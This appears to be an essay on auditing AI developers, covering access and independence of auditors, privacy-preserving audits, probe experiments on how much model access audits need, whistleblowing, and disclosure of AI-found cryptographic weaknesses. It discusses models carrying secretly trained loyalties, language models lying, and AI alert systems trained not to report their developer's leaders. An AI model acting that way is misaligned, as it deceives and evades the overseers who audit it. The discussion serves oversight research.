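Suppose a company claims that nobody, including its chief executive, can use a model without its safeguards. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the safeguards and read the company's description of who has access. At AAL-2, the auditor might also inspect access records and interview engineers. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out an unrestricted copy on computers the company had never mentioned. An executive who has trained a secret loyalty into a model is deceiving the auditor, so only AAL-4, the highest level, would reliably rule out such a loyalty. Nobody can yet reach that level.

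Greater access also creates security risks. An auditor who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could leak the whole model. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under strict confidentiality agreements. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company won't show outsiders. But if the company supplied that system, a secret loyalty could corrupt both the summary and the model being audited, so the auditor should bring one from another developer.

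The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in fell well short of this. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

If a company chooses and pays its auditors, they may lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They propose giving the full reports to boards and executives, but to regulators only in some cases. But when an audit covers the executives themselves, at least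 one body outside the company should always receive the full report directly.

### Auditing data without seeing it

Software can reduce the conflict between access and security. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an audit of the French video platform Dailymotion that used tools from the non-profit OpenMined. The researchers wanted to know whether the platform's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos.

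Dailymotion put data about its videos, including how strongly the algorithm recommended each one, on a secure server. It gave the researchers made-up data in the same format so that they could write and test their analysis code. They sent Dailymotion the code with an explanation, and after the company approved it, the server ran it on the real data. The researchers received the results without seeing the real data. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

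A later trial dealt with a harder case, in which both sides had secrets. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, wanted to test a model with biology questions that the developer could not read, while Anthropic, acting as the developer, wanted to keep the model's weights private. They used a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved, and the test took less than two hours. The organisers tested the method without risking real secrets by using GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of questions. Beers and Toner say that using the method on the largest models will take significant engineering work.

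In both cases the company could refuse a question. Dailymotion risked little by allowing a study of suggestive videos, but an executive with something to hide would reject any question that might reveal it. Beers and Toner therefore want legislation that can compel companies to allow important research. A company could also delete records before an audit or substitute a different model. A law could require the company to publish a cryptographic commitment to each model and each log when it creates them, so that an auditor could detect later changes.

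### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues tested how far more data or computing power could make up for auditors' limited access to a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each probe's access to the model, the number of queries it could use and its size. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answers. At higher levels, it also received the scores behind the answers, and then the calculations in the hidden layers between the model's input and output.

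| Audit task | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and larger probes |
| Detecting when a developer swaps in the answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially early ones |
| Detecting lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

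Auditors need many queries to measure a model's fairness precisely. Suppose a model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 45% from another, a gap of 15 percentage points. If an auditor sends 50 random applications from each group, the estimate of the gap will have a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to be much use. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about one point, and the auditor still needs only the model's answers.

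If the developer is substituting answers, however, more queries may only produce more false ones. Early layers are close to the original input, which may be why mismatches are easier to spot there. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to auditing a dishonest company, and it is where access mattered most. In detecting lies, access to more layers added little after the first. On kinds of lies that were not in the probes' training data, more access didn't always help, but larger probes did.

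These results come from small classifiers and openly available language models, so a regulator can't use them to determine how much access a frontier audit needs. But they suggest that one access rule for every audit would be a mistake. A company could reasonably keep its model's internals private during a fairness audit if it allowed thousands of queries. It would have a much weaker case for doing so if the auditor were checking whether the company is cheating.

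### Employees who know before the auditors

Employees see problems every day that an auditor who visits once a year may miss. According to press reports cited by Görgen, OpenAI employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees had taken their warning to people who controlled that schedule and had a reason not to delay it.

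Under SB 53, a developer can't punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for telling California's attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an engineer on another team who comes across a secret loyalty may not count as responsible for safety risks. And an employee worried about poor monitoring can't easily know in advance whether it amounts to a catastrophic risk.

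Employees who speak out can lose money as well as their jobs. OpenAI once told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped these terms after Vox reported them in May 2024. Even without such terms, employees whose wealth is mostly in company shares may stay silent because a scandal could reduce the shares' value.

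Companies have legitimate reasons to fear leaks, since an employee who misunderstands a project could expose a dangerous method without revealing any wrongdoing. Forethought proposes secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. An outside body with security clearances could receive the full report, question the company and correct a mistaken employee without publishing the method. It should accept reports from contractors and from staff outside the safety team. Legislators from more than one party should also be able to hear from employees directly, in case the body's leaders depend on the president.

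Whistleblowing will be less effective if AI systems do most of the work and few people see it. The automatic coup alerts that Forethought proposes could partly make up for this, as could logs of internal AI use that people review. But an AI system could raise many false alerts, and its developer could train it not to report the developer's own leaders. Auditors should therefore test the system by staging requests that ought to trigger an alert, including some that appear to come from the chief executive.

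### The cryptography findings

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. They announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

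The case for keeping the details secret for a time is strong. Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, and organisations can take years to replace a method that turns out to be weak. If the companies published an attack before the method was replaced, criminals could use it. Security researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale when they find a flaw in a program. They usually tell its maker privately, then publish after a set deadline, often 90 days.

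Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who co-wrote the 2017 proposal for checking secret laws, accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If researchers elsewhere find the same weaknesses, a pause in the United States would mainly delay the repairs.

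An older case supports her. In the 1970s, while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, IBM discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers. It strengthened the design against this attack but kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA. Outside experts noticed unexplained choices in the design and suspected the agency of planting a weakness. Two researchers in Israel published the same method in 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that the company had known of it and that the unexplained choices had made the cipher stronger. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to shorten the cipher's key, which made it easier to break by trying every possible key. For more than 15 years, outsiders could not tell which of the agency's interventions had helped them.

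The NSA has the same conflict of interest today, because it protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. It may want a weakness repaired for the first job but find it useful for the second. The companies also have reasons to cooperate with the agency, especially after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed what the government can do to a supplier. Whoever holds a practical attack might be able to read an opponent's messages or forge a software update, and having that capability exclusively could help them seize power.

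Several groups outside the companies and the NSA could check the decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets the government's encryption standards, has cryptographers who could judge how serious a weakness is, but it belongs to the same executive branch as the NSA. Congress's intelligence committees are outside that branch but would need technical advice. A better panel would combine legislators from both parties with academic cryptographers whom neither the companies nor the NSA had chosen. Its members would need the full findings, because if they saw only a summary saying there was no immediate threat, they would have to trust the people they were checking.

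The panel could first establish who is exposed and how long a repair would take. It could then set a date for publishing each finding and require reasons for any extension. Until that date, the public could see the number of findings, the deadlines and any votes to extend them. The panel might have to wait to name the affected methods, because rivals who learn only that an attack exists would know where to look.

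The companies could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each finding now, so that nobody could later change the record of what they knew. If a finding weakened the functions used to make commitments, they would have to use a different method or leave a sealed paper copy with a court. The panel's most important power would be to publish a finding after the deadline even if the companies and the NSA both objected.
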